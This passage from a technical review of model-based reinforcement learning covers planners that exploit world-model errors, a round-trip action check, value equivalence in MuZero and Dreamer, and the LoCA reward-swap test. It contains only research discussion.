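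The title refers to image classifiers. If a computer adjusts an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, the result may look nothing like a cat. Planning is a similar search, over actions instead of pixels. Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed, and *genuine* if it works.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

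The main experiments used published models with their weights unchanged. DINO-WM planned on Wall, where a dot has to pass through a door into the next room. LeWorldModel planned on the cube task and in a two-room maze. Both models predict one latent state for each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. CEM ran its usual 30 iterations. The test works as follows:

1. **Draw a problem.** The start and the goal image come from the model's published evaluation.
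2. **Take the current plan.** After each iteration, this is the mean of CEM's sampling distribution, which the planner would return if it stopped there.
3. **Execute it.** The simulator runs the whole plan from the original start, without replanning.
4. **Compare the costs.** The *predicted cost* is the planner's own distance to the goal. The *true cost* is the same distance, computed from the image that the simulator produces.

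The *adversarial rate* is the share of problems solved by the plan of at least one iteration that the final plan fails.

On Wall, success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost began to rise after iteration 11. Success fell much less on the other two tasks, from 68 to 64 per cent for the cube and from 80 to 77 per cent in the two rooms.

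*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same curve for DINO-WM on Wall. Success peaked at 57.6 per cent, also at iteration 11, and fell to 35.6 per cent at iteration 30. On Push-T, success levelled off without falling.

| Model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
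| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reaching arm | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | Two rooms | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | Two rooms | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
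| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Agrawal and colleagues found that predicted and real distances stayed close to each other under CEM in one maze. The Wall results show that CEM doesn't always keep them close.

The adversarial rate includes 64 Wall problems, but the net loss from the best iteration was about 25. CEM solved 122 of the 148 Wall problems at some point, but never more than about 83 at the same iteration. Many plans must therefore have switched between success and failure during the search, and some of the early successes were probably lucky. Still, in all 61 Wall problems where the failing plan could be compared with the one that had worked, the model gave the failing plan a lower cost. These are ranking errors in the sense of Cai and colleagues, so a more thorough search with the same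 scores can't fix them.

### Why predicted scores miss the failures

The obvious remedy is to detect adversarial plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for doing this on problems that CEM had solved, where each later plan either still worked or had turned adversarial. They measured each score's AUROC, the probability that a random failing plan is rated more suspicious than a random working one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1.

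| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of the other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The predicted cost is nearly useless for telling adversarial plans from successful ones, because the planner has already made it low for both. Novelty scores also fail, because the planner searches for a prediction that resembles the goal image, which shows an ordinary state. The predicted future therefore looks normal even when the actions don't lead to it. On the cube task, 95 per cent of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be, as did all but one on Wall.

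The planned actions are slightly more useful for detecting adversarial plans on Wall, where many of these plans use unusually large actions. Clipping every action to the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate there from 52 to 37 per cent and raised success from 39 to 52 per cent. On the cube task, only 3 per cent of actions were outside that range before clipping, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent. The adversarial plans on that task combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicts wrongly, so limiting individual actions cannot prevent them.

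The adversarial rate needs to be read together with the success rate, because a planner can have a low adversarial rate just by finding few plans that work in the model. In the two rooms, for example, clipping cut the adversarial rate from 7 to 1 per cent, but success also fell from 77 to 70 per cent.

Stopping the search early doesn't work either if the planner can use only its own predicted costs. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that ends the search when the predicted cost stops improving. On Wall, the cost kept improving, so the search ran for 29 of the 30 iterations on average and solved 36.4 per cent of the problems. They also prove that no deterministic rule based only on the costs can always stop at the best point. They construct two problems whose costs fall identically but whose best stopping points differ. Any such rule must stop both searches at the same iteration, so it gets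 at least one of them wrong.

The decline after iteration 11 fits the optimizer's curse. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost, but at iteration 20 only 44 per cent did. If the errors are independent of the true costs, this share equals 1/(1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the errors divided by that of the true costs. σ² is then about 0.18 at iteration 10 and 1.3 at iteration 20, so by iteration 20 the model's errors varied more across candidates than the true costs did.

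One likely reason is that the search makes the candidates more alike. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed 64 candidates from the first and the last round of a small CEM search. They measured how far the model's top-ranked candidate fell short of the best one, on a scale where 0 is the best candidate and 1 is a random pick. For JEPA-WM, the shortfall rose from 0.31 in the first round to 0.58 in the last on Push-T, and from 0.39 to 0.61 on PointMaze. On Wall it hardly changed, from 0.37 to 0.38, so similarity between candidates can't be the whole explanation there.

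### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues repair the planner without changing the world model. Their *round-trip check* goes from the planned actions to the predicted states and back to actions, and penalises plans for which the two sets of actions disagree:

1. **Train an inverse network.** A small network g sees two consecutive latent states from the recorded data and learns to predict the sum of the five actions between them.
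2. **Roll out.** The world model predicts the states ẑ₀, ẑ₁, …, ẑ_H for a candidate plan of H blocks, as usual.
3. **Read the actions back.** The network g estimates the sum of each block from the predicted states before and after it.
4. **Measure the mismatch.** With s(aₜ) as the planned sum of block t, the residual is

   r(**a**) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖².

5. **Add it to the cost.** The planner ranks candidates by

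   c̃(**a**) = ĉ(**a**) + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r(**a**),

   where ĉ is the predicted cost and σ(·) is here the standard deviation over the candidates of the current iteration.

With β = 1, the penalty varies as much among the candidates as the predicted cost does. The researchers chose β for each task from four values, using about 50 separate problems.

The check uses sums of actions because two states often don't determine the single actions between them. A dot that moves five units to the right in one block could have taken five steps of 1, or steps of 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0. A network given only the two end states can do no better than predict the average, say 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. If the plan was 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, the squared error is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 even though the plan is good, while the error in the sum is zero. In the two-room maze, a network trained to predict the sums explained 96 per cent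 of their variance, but one trained to predict single actions did no better than always predicting their mean.

The residual only has to be larger for the adversarial plan than for the genuine one, by enough to offset the better score the model wrongly gives the adversarial plan. This is easier than reliably detecting adversarial plans because the planner only compares candidates for the same problem.

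| Success rate with CEM | Wall | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no check | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| One plan, stopped at the best iteration | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| One plan, single actions read back | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| One plan, round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Replanning, no check | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| Replanning, single actions read back | 76% | 75% | 83% |
| Replanning, round-trip check | 89% | 81% | 87% |

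On Wall, the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Training the inverse network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for the cube task, and using it added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time. The largest gain was with MPPI on JEPA-WM, where success on Wall rose from 56 to 94 per cent. With CEM on DINO-WM's Wall task, a penalty on disagreement between five predictors, similar to MOPO's, gave a success rate of 61 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the check.

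The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, although only slightly on the reaching arm, from 37 to 41 per cent. It brought no significant gain for the other six and sometimes seemed to do harm. JEPA-WM's success rate fell from 67 to 52 per cent on Push-T, and DINO-WM's from 100 to 92 per cent on PointMaze. The sum of a block is probably the wrong quantity in PointMaze, where an action is a force on a ball and an early push carries the ball further than a late one of the same strength. Tian and colleagues recommend running their test first and skipping the check for planners with a low adversarial rate.

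### Wrong labels in the Wall data

The highest adversarial rates come from an error in the training data. DINO-WM receives both an image and the dot's numerical position. In the published Wall data, the dot moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal because the validation data contained the same error. It therefore predicts only half of the real change in numerical position, and the planner exploits this by choosing actions that are too large.

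Tian and colleagues tested this explanation by training the model further on corrected positions. Without the check, CEM's success rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent, and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 per cent. The same extra training on the original labels raised success to only 42 per cent on a subset of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the corrections.

The 52 per cent rate is therefore weak evidence of how often planners exploit models trained on sound data. Four of the seven high rates come from Wall. The researchers report the correction only for DINO-WM with CEM, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed to the two JEPA-WM rates. The other three high rates come from LeWorldModel, at 16 and 17 per cent on the cube task and 47 per cent on the reaching arm.

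The cube result has some independent support. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) ran LeWorldModel on the cube task with replanning and compared the predicted cost just before execution with that at the start of the next search, after the model had received a new image. Of 150 episodes, 23.3 per cent failed with a more than fivefold rise in cost, and another 11.3 per cent failed without such a rise. About two thirds of the failures thus followed a far too optimistic prediction, though the measure exaggerates this somewhat because costs are always higher at the start of a search than at the end. With a different dynamics model, SALT, only 2 per cent of episodes failed with such a rise.

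### ACID and LEAP

The idea of checking a plan by inferring its actions from the predicted states comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026). Its planner infers the action behind each predicted transition and adds the mismatch with the planned action to the objective it minimizes. The paper reports consistent gains for four world models on six tasks. ACID and the round-trip check have the same target when the model predicts a state after every action, but they differ when one predicted state covers a block of actions.

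The single-action rows in the table above use ACID's target and published weights but the small network from the round-trip check, so they test the choice of target, not ACID as a whole. With that target, replanning on Wall did worse than with no check, at 76 per cent compared with 88.

Both checks could fail if the model's predictions encode the action in a way that real transitions don't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ATM* that this can happen because the world model receives the action as an input. They train one inverse network on real transitions and another on predicted ones, then test each on both kinds. If the network trained on predictions does well on predictions but badly on real transitions, the model is encoding the action in this way. An inverse network trained on such predictions could pass an adversarial plan. The round-trip check avoids the most direct form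 of this problem by training its network only on real transitions.

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, introduce their planner, LEAP, with a Push-T example. In it, CEM lowered the predicted cost from 4.75, the value for an expert's actions, to 4.40, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's. This alone doesn't show that the plan failed, since many action sequences reach the same goal. Tian and colleagues also found an adversarial rate of only 8 per cent for this model and task.

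LEAP adds a second measure of success. A decoder estimates named quantities, such as positions, from the predicted latent state, and the planner minimises

E(**a**) = C_latent(**a**) + 10 · E_state(**a**),

where C_latent is the usual squared distance to the goal image, and E_state compares the decoded quantities with their goal values over the last two predicted states. A network trained on recorded action sequences supplies the starting plan. A gradient method then refines it, and the planner clips the result to the allowed actions.

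Across four tasks with LeWorldModel and replanning, LEAP raised average success from 77.5 to 94.8 per cent. Most of the gain came from the new search. In a smaller comparison, CEM averaged 77 per cent, LEAP's search with only the usual distance averaged 91, and the full method, which adds the decoded quantities, averaged 96.5.

The decoder can help when two different states look alike in latent space, but it uses the same prediction as the usual cost. If the model predicts that the dot has passed through a wall, the decoder will place the dot on the far side, and both cost terms will be low. The round-trip check can catch such a plan because it also uses the planned actions. LEAP is also harder to use with a new goal because it needs the goal as a list of numbers and a starting network trained on similar behaviour.

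### The effect of replanning

A single search without replanning makes planners look worse than they are in normal use. With replanning, CEM on Wall succeeded 88 per cent of the time without the round-trip check and 89 per cent with it. The published Wall procedure also stops each search after ten iterations, just before the plans get worse. The check still improved the first plan, which solved 66 per cent of the problems with the check and 54 per cent without it. On the cube task, the check raised success from 70 to 81 per cent even with replanning, so replanning doesn't always make up for bad plans.

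Zhang and Li also found that the benefit of replanning depends on the task. With JEPA-WM and a full-sized search, replanning raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 per cent on PointMaze and from 73.6 to 87.5 per cent on Wall, but only from 67.4 to 68.1 per cent on Push-T. They treat the success of a single plan as a diagnostic to report alongside the usual figure, though it is already the usual figure for some systems, such as JEPA-WM, whose published evaluation executes one plan per episode.

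Zhang and Li's results also show how much depends on the particular model. A single plan with DINO-WM solved 64.6 per cent of their Wall problems after 30 rounds, up from 16 per cent with a much smaller search. Tian and colleagues reported 39 per cent. The cause of the difference is unclear, because Zhang and Li used a separately trained copy of DINO-WM, slightly longer plans and a smaller elite set. More searching can therefore help or hurt on the same task with the same kind of model.

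### One form of reward

Every problem in these experiments has a different goal, but the reward is always a distance to a desired state. The study by Tian and colleagues therefore shows that planners exploit models under goals chosen after training. It doesn't show whether a new kind of reward makes this more common, because the experiments have no earlier reward to compare with.

A reversed cost, like the one Sobal and colleagues used, could change which errors the planner finds. A planner that moves away from a state has no familiar image to match and could choose predictions unlike anything in the data, where novelty scores might work better. The round-trip check could work in both cases without retraining, since its inverse network doesn't take a goal as input, but the check's weight β might need retuning.

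## Does training a model on reward tie it to one goal?

Training on a single reward can tie a world model to one goal, because the model only has to keep what affects that reward. Models that also learn to predict images or latent states keep more, and most of their skill comes from learning those predictions. But they can still miss information needed for a new reward. Training on many different rewards can produce knowledge that is useful for new goals.

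### Models that only have to be right about value

The *value equivalence* principle defines exactly what a model may get wrong. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The *Bellman update* of v adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next state:

(U_π v)(s) = E[R(s, a) + γv(s′)],

where π chooses the action a and the real dynamics produce s′. Let Û_π v be the same quantity computed with the learned model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the model value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if

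Û_π v = U_π v for every policy π and function v in the set.

The model can predict the wrong next state as long as that state has the right value on average. In an environment with 100 states, the model has 99 free next-state probabilities for each state and action. Matching the average of one function removes one degree of freedom, and each further independent function removes another. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model remains once the functions and policies are varied enough.

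*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the condition. A *proper* value-equivalent model only has to give each chosen policy its true value, and many models can do so even if every policy is chosen. A policy that is optimal in any of those models is also optimal in the environment, but only for the reward that defined the values. The model can assign arbitrary dynamics to anything that doesn't affect those values, such as the background of an image.

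For example, suppose a robot has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. It can wait, move the cup straight across, which breaks a vase, or take a longer way round. The old reward is 1 for every step the cup is on the shelf, minus 0.1 for taking the long way. The cup then stays on the shelf whatever the robot does. The learned model predicts the cup correctly, but in the model the vase never breaks. The new reward also subtracts 2 for every step with a broken vase. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

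| Reward | Route | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Straight across | 9 | 9 |
| Old | Long way | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| New | Straight across | 9 | −9 |
| New | Long way | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Under the old reward, the model predicts every policy's value correctly, so testing its predicted returns could not reveal the error. Under the new reward, the planner breaks the vase. In the telescoping lemma, D for that move rises from 0 to 20, which accounts for the gap of 0.9 × 20 = 18. A model trained only on the old reward might not represent the vase at all, and then nobody could compute the new reward from its latent state.

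### MuZero's loss

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari games, is the best-known system built this way. It plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible action sequences and spends more of its simulations on promising branches. One training example works as follows:

1. **Encode.** A network turns a recorded state into a latent state.
2. **Unroll.** A dynamics network applies the next K recorded actions one by one, predicting a new latent state and a reward each time.
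3. **Predict.** Another network predicts a policy and a value from each latent state.
4. **Compare.** The loss measures how far these predictions are from their targets.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, write the loss as

L = Σ [CE(π̂ₖ, πₖ) + CE(v̂ₖ, vₖ) + CE(r̂ₖ, rₖ)],

summed over k from 0 to K, where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The policy target πₖ records how often the tree search tried each action. The value target vₖ combines the real rewards over the next few steps with an estimate of what follows, and rₖ is the real reward.

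No term in MuZero's loss compares a predicted latent state with a later image. The policy target also depends on the old reward, because it comes from a search for actions that maximise that reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* shows that, under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss also minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

Anand and colleagues trained a separate network to turn MuZero's latent states back into images, to see what information the states kept. In the game Chaser, the current latent state contained the precise position of the player's character, but the state predicted five steps ahead did not. A version of MuZero that also learned to reconstruct images kept track of the position. Without that extra training, the model lost a feature that probably mattered even for the reward it was trained on.

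### MuZero's model outside familiar behaviour

The most thorough study of these models comes from He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the environment gave.

For an agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. MuZero's models were therefore not truly value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data. Across all possible sequences of four or eight actions, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose, in all three environments. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also had large errors when evaluating policies that the same agent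 learned later. A planner is unlikely to discover a better policy if its model evaluates that policy inaccurately.

MuZero can still play well because a *policy prior*, the network's prediction of which actions the search will favour, guides the search. At each point in the tree, the search tries the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · π̂(a) · √N / (1 + Nₐ),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value, π̂(a) its probability under the prior, N the number of visits so far and Nₐ the number that took this action. The factor c is about 1.25. After 100 visits, an untried action with a prior probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 6, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets about 0.01. The search will rarely try the second action.

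To test the model itself, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random rollouts in the model and ran the search with and without the prior. Search without the prior worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. More simulations quickly made up for the missing prior with the true dynamics, but not with the learned model. Breakout is weaker evidence because removing the prior there did not hurt search with the learned model more than search with the true dynamics.

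The prior therefore steers the search towards actions the model predicts well, which hides some of the model's errors. He and colleagues confirmed in Cart Pole that value errors were smaller for sequences explored with the prior than without it. After a reward swap, keeping the prior would favour behaviour suited to the old reward, but removing it would send the search where the model is less reliable.

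The study did not test a new reward. It also had no comparison model trained to predict images from the same data, so the narrow data could explain much of the error. He et al. expect that other losses may generalise better when data is scarce, because they provide more information to learn from.

### How much of Dreamer's model comes from reward

A Dreamer agent's world model learns to predict rewards, but also to reconstruct the camera image and predict its own next latent state. Researchers can measure what each signal contributes by stopping its *gradients*, the corrections it sends back through the network. If the reward predictor's gradients don't reach the rest of the model, the predictor still learns to predict reward from the latent state, but it no longer influences what that state contains.

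*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports this experiment for DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games:

| Signal removed | Worse | Better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 51 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward prediction | 22 | 15 | 18 |

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, this time removing the gradients from both reward and value prediction. They found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

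Predicting latent states can replace reconstruction. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, trained a Dreamer agent to predict an encoding of the next image instead of the image itself. On Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the agent scored 16.2 per cent, about the same as DreamerV3's 14.5. The score fell to 12.7 without reward gradients and to 3.2 without the new prediction loss. Reward therefore helped shape the model, but far less than prediction did.

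*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* suggests that a model less specific to past rewards may generalise better, since removing the reward signal helped in some games. The experiments can't confirm this, because they scored each agent on the same reward it had trained with.

### High scores with inaccurate models

A planner's success under the old reward is also poor evidence that its world model has the dynamics right. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn from reward, with LeWorldModel, which doesn't. They rolled each model forward without new images and measured how much of the variation in the later latent states it predicted, with 100 per cent being a perfect score.

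On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, using only images, TD-MPC2 scored 30 per cent for prediction accuracy after ten steps, DreamerV3 64 per cent and LeWorldModel 97 per cent. Across the study's three tasks, the controllers of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, which were both trained on reward, could succeed even when their rollouts were very inaccurate. LeWorldModel had the most accurate predictions but earned a reward of only 151 on the pole task from images, compared with 757 when it received positions and velocities directly.

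Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the reward-trained agents' policy and value networks may compensate for a poor model. Those networks would be of little use after a reward swap. LeWorldModel's planner depends entirely on the model's predictions. The researchers checked those predictions over 30 steps, but a full swing-up takes longer than that.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training. The test used random movements, whereas agents such as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 normally collect data while pursuing a reward. DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct images, so its inaccurate rollouts show that reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee accurate dynamics.

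### One reward or many

How many different things a model has to predict can matter more than whether those things are rewards. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a Dreamer-style model on images containing four hidden task variables and a much more conspicuous distraction. When the model had to predict one value, its latent state captured 10 per cent of the variation in the four variables, compared with 76.5 per cent when it had to predict all four. When trained on one, two, three or four independent combinations of the variables, the model added exactly that many to its latent state.

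The images contained enough information to recover all four variables, but reconstruction mostly captured the distraction. So a model that learns by predicting images can also miss a small detail that a new reward depends on. In another version, where the variables were easy to see in every frame, reconstruction captured them and a single reward was enough.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works out how many reward functions it takes to determine an environment's dynamics. In a maze with one goal, the best possible value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the goal. If two squares are equally far from the goal, you can't tell from their values which one an action leads to. With deterministic dynamics and finitely many states, almost any reward function avoids such ties, so one is enough in principle. However, simple goal rewards are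 often among the exceptions.

Determining the dynamics takes more rewards when transitions are random. Having as many rewards as states is generally enough. For any number of states from four up, there are environments whose dynamics can't be determined from one reward, even if the values of all policies at all discount factors are known.

Letcher and colleagues then tried to recover dynamics from model-free agents. Their method searches for the transition model that best fits an agent's action values and rewards. They trained agents to move the fingertip of a simulated two-joint arm to one of four positions. The recovered model was very accurate, even though the agents' action values were only roughly right. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model came close to the best possible return on new goals, including one for joint velocity, which no training reward had depended on.

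In another task, agents trained on positions and agents trained on velocities produced almost identical models. This is strong evidence that reward training need not tie an agent's knowledge to one goal. But the method worked with the full state, including velocities, so no information could be lost by encoding an image. The method also adds a step that ordinary planners don't have.

### Tests with new rewards

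Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 10 or 45 simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World and tested it on tasks with rewards it had not seen. They also tested a version of MuZero with image reconstruction and a similar agent that used Q-learning instead of a model. They fine-tuned each agent on the new tasks for another 10 million steps.

| Training tasks | Agent | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks | After fine-tuning |
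|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction raised the average normalised score from 0.50 to 0.57 on new levels of familiar games, but made almost no difference on new tasks before fine-tuning. Anand and colleagues suggest that the model may give too much weight to features of the training tasks, and that its data may also be too narrow. The new-task test isn't a clean reward swap, because the agents had to learn the new reward.

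Tamassia and colleagues gave their agents the new reward directly. They trained models to reach a fixed goal in five environments: small and large versions of two navigation environments, plus the box-pushing game Sokoban. They then moved the goal to the opposite side or, in Sokoban, changed where the boxes had to go. The reward used only the named properties in their design, such as the agent's position, while the direction the agent faced stayed in the latent state.

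With the new reward, tree search solved 75.6 per cent of the test episodes without further training. The same search with a perfect simulator solved 79.3 per cent, so model errors reduced success only slightly overall. Success averaged 93 per cent on easy tasks and 51 per cent on hard ones, where the goal was further away. When the researchers labelled the named properties in only a few places during training, overall success was 69.6 per cent.

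The researchers also trained new policies inside each frozen world model. Models with fully labelled properties adapted to all five new tasks almost immediately. The same design without labels adapted to four of the five after learning a new reward predictor from relabelled recordings. DreamerV3 adapted to none with the same relabelling and a frozen world model. When the researchers let its whole world model change, it adapted only to the smallest grid.

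DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in Sokoban or the large grid, so its failures there are weak evidence about reward swapping. Better evidence that an ordinary latent state can be hard to reuse comes from the other three environments, where it had reliably learned the original task.

### The case for a narrower model

A model with limited capacity may do worse at every task if it is trained to predict everything. Suppose a small model can track either a large flickering screen or a small ball. Tracking the screen improves its image predictions more, but only the ball affects the reward. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest likelihood can fail to be value equivalent even when another model of the same size would be. In their experiments, value-equivalent models could outperform conventional ones with the same capacity limits.

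Results with larger agents are mixed. Hauri and Zenke describe MuDreamer, a version of Dreamer that learns by predicting actions and values instead of images. In earlier work it matched Dreamer on standard benchmarks and did better with naturalistic backgrounds, which are full of irrelevant detail. But it scored only 7.3 per cent on Crafter, about half DreamerV3's score. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power, so reconstructing images did not prevent it from doing well there.

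A narrow model is easiest to justify when its designers know which rewards it will be used with. They could then train it to predict values for all of those rewards, which would keep more information about the environment than training on one, while still leaving out irrelevant detail. A cup-moving robot's model would then learn about the vase if any of those rewards depended on it.

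## Do agents that learn their own reward model change course when the reward changes?

In the standard test, well-known agents that learn their own reward model mostly failed to change course when the reward changed. PlaNet and DreamerV2 kept failing, and MuZero adapted only after more training. These results date from 2020 to 2023, and nobody seems to have run the test on a newer agent. The failures come mainly from the reward model and the value function, and researchers have found fixes that work in small environments.

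An agent that learns its own reward model receives only a numerical reward after each step. It has to work out from experience which states give reward, and it isn't told when that changes.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues turned the revaluation experiments on animals into a test for artificial agents, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T2 always pays 2. Reaching T1 pays 4 at first and 1 later, and nothing else pays. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside this zone can't leave it before the episode ends. The test runs as follows:

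1. **Learn the first task.** The agent starts from anywhere and trains until it does well. T1 pays 4.
2. **Change the reward.** T1 now pays 1. Every training episode starts inside the zone, so the agent experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. **Test everywhere.** At intervals, the researchers pause the agent's learning and start it outside the zone.

The change is local, but it reverses the best route almost everywhere. In the simplest version, a grid 25 squares long, the discount factor is 0.97, so a reward loses half its value for every 23 steps. The agent should therefore go to T1 before the change and T2 after it, unless the other is at least 23 steps closer. An agent with a good model has already learned the way to T2 and the reward there. Once it has learned that the reward at T1 is now only 1, it can work out the new route without revisiting the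 rest of the grid.

The original version added a third phase, in which the agent trained everywhere again, and measured how long it took to adapt:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ,

where fᵢ is the share of episodes in test i that end at T2, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that has adapted by the end of the second phase has a regret of zero.

Wan and colleagues simplified this evaluation in 2022. They classify an agent as adaptive or not by comparing its return during the second phase with the best possible return. They argue that the speed of retraining in the third phase is weak evidence of planning, because better exploration or a better representation also speeds it up.

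### Three planners that differ only after the swap

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple methods on the grid, with a quarter of all moves replaced by random ones. Each method keeps a table of values V and improves one entry at a time with its learned model:

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

The first method picks the state to update at random from the whole grid. The second updates only the state the agent is in. The third picks at random, like the first, but its model predicts two steps ahead instead of one.

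All three learned the first task about equally fast. After the swap, only the first of them found the new best policy. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, outperformed those two only because it kept heading for T1 and collected the reward of 1.

The second method failed because it updated values only inside the zone. Its values everywhere else still reflected T1's old reward of 4, even though its model was correct.

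The third method failed because its model contained the old policy. A two-step model takes the current state and one action as input, so the agent's policy during training determines the second action. What the model learns is

T₂(s″ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s′) · T(s″ | s′, a′),

summed over s′ and a′, where π is the old policy. Suppose that T1 is at the left end of a corridor, T2 is at the right end, and nothing is random. The old policy always goes left. A step to the right followed by a step to the left returns the agent to where it started, so the model predicts that choosing "right" leads nowhere. The planner cannot find the route to T2 from a distance, even if its reward model is perfect. A planner that supplies every action in a rollout itself avoids this problem.

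Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same effect in their version of the grid. The table shows the regret, in thousands of steps, for agents that learned the second task from scratch and for agents that had first gone through the swap.

| Method | From scratch | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ), model-free | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| One-step model, full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same, learning at a tenth of the rate | 78.8 | 0 |
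| One-step model, current state only | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Two-step model, current state only | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Five-step model, current state only | 34.5 | 34.8 |

Agents that looked further ahead learned a single task faster but adapted to the reward swap much more slowly. A one-step model learned very slowly but adapted at once, provided it had finished learning before the test. How fast an agent learns one task is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle a new reward.

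### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak cart has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill and T2 was standing still in the valley. Depending on its settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240 to 6,120 steps, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ), so it adapted faster but not immediately. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of the submitted paper called the description of these experiments unclear but accepted the main result that MuZero's regret was not zero.

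Wan and colleagues suspect that MuZero's value function is partly responsible. With each recorded step, MuZero stores a value target calculated by its tree search at the time, and it later trains its value network on these targets. During the second phase, the targets for states outside the zone still reflect the old reward. This resembles the failure of the method that updates only the current state. The researchers did not test their explanation by changing MuZero.

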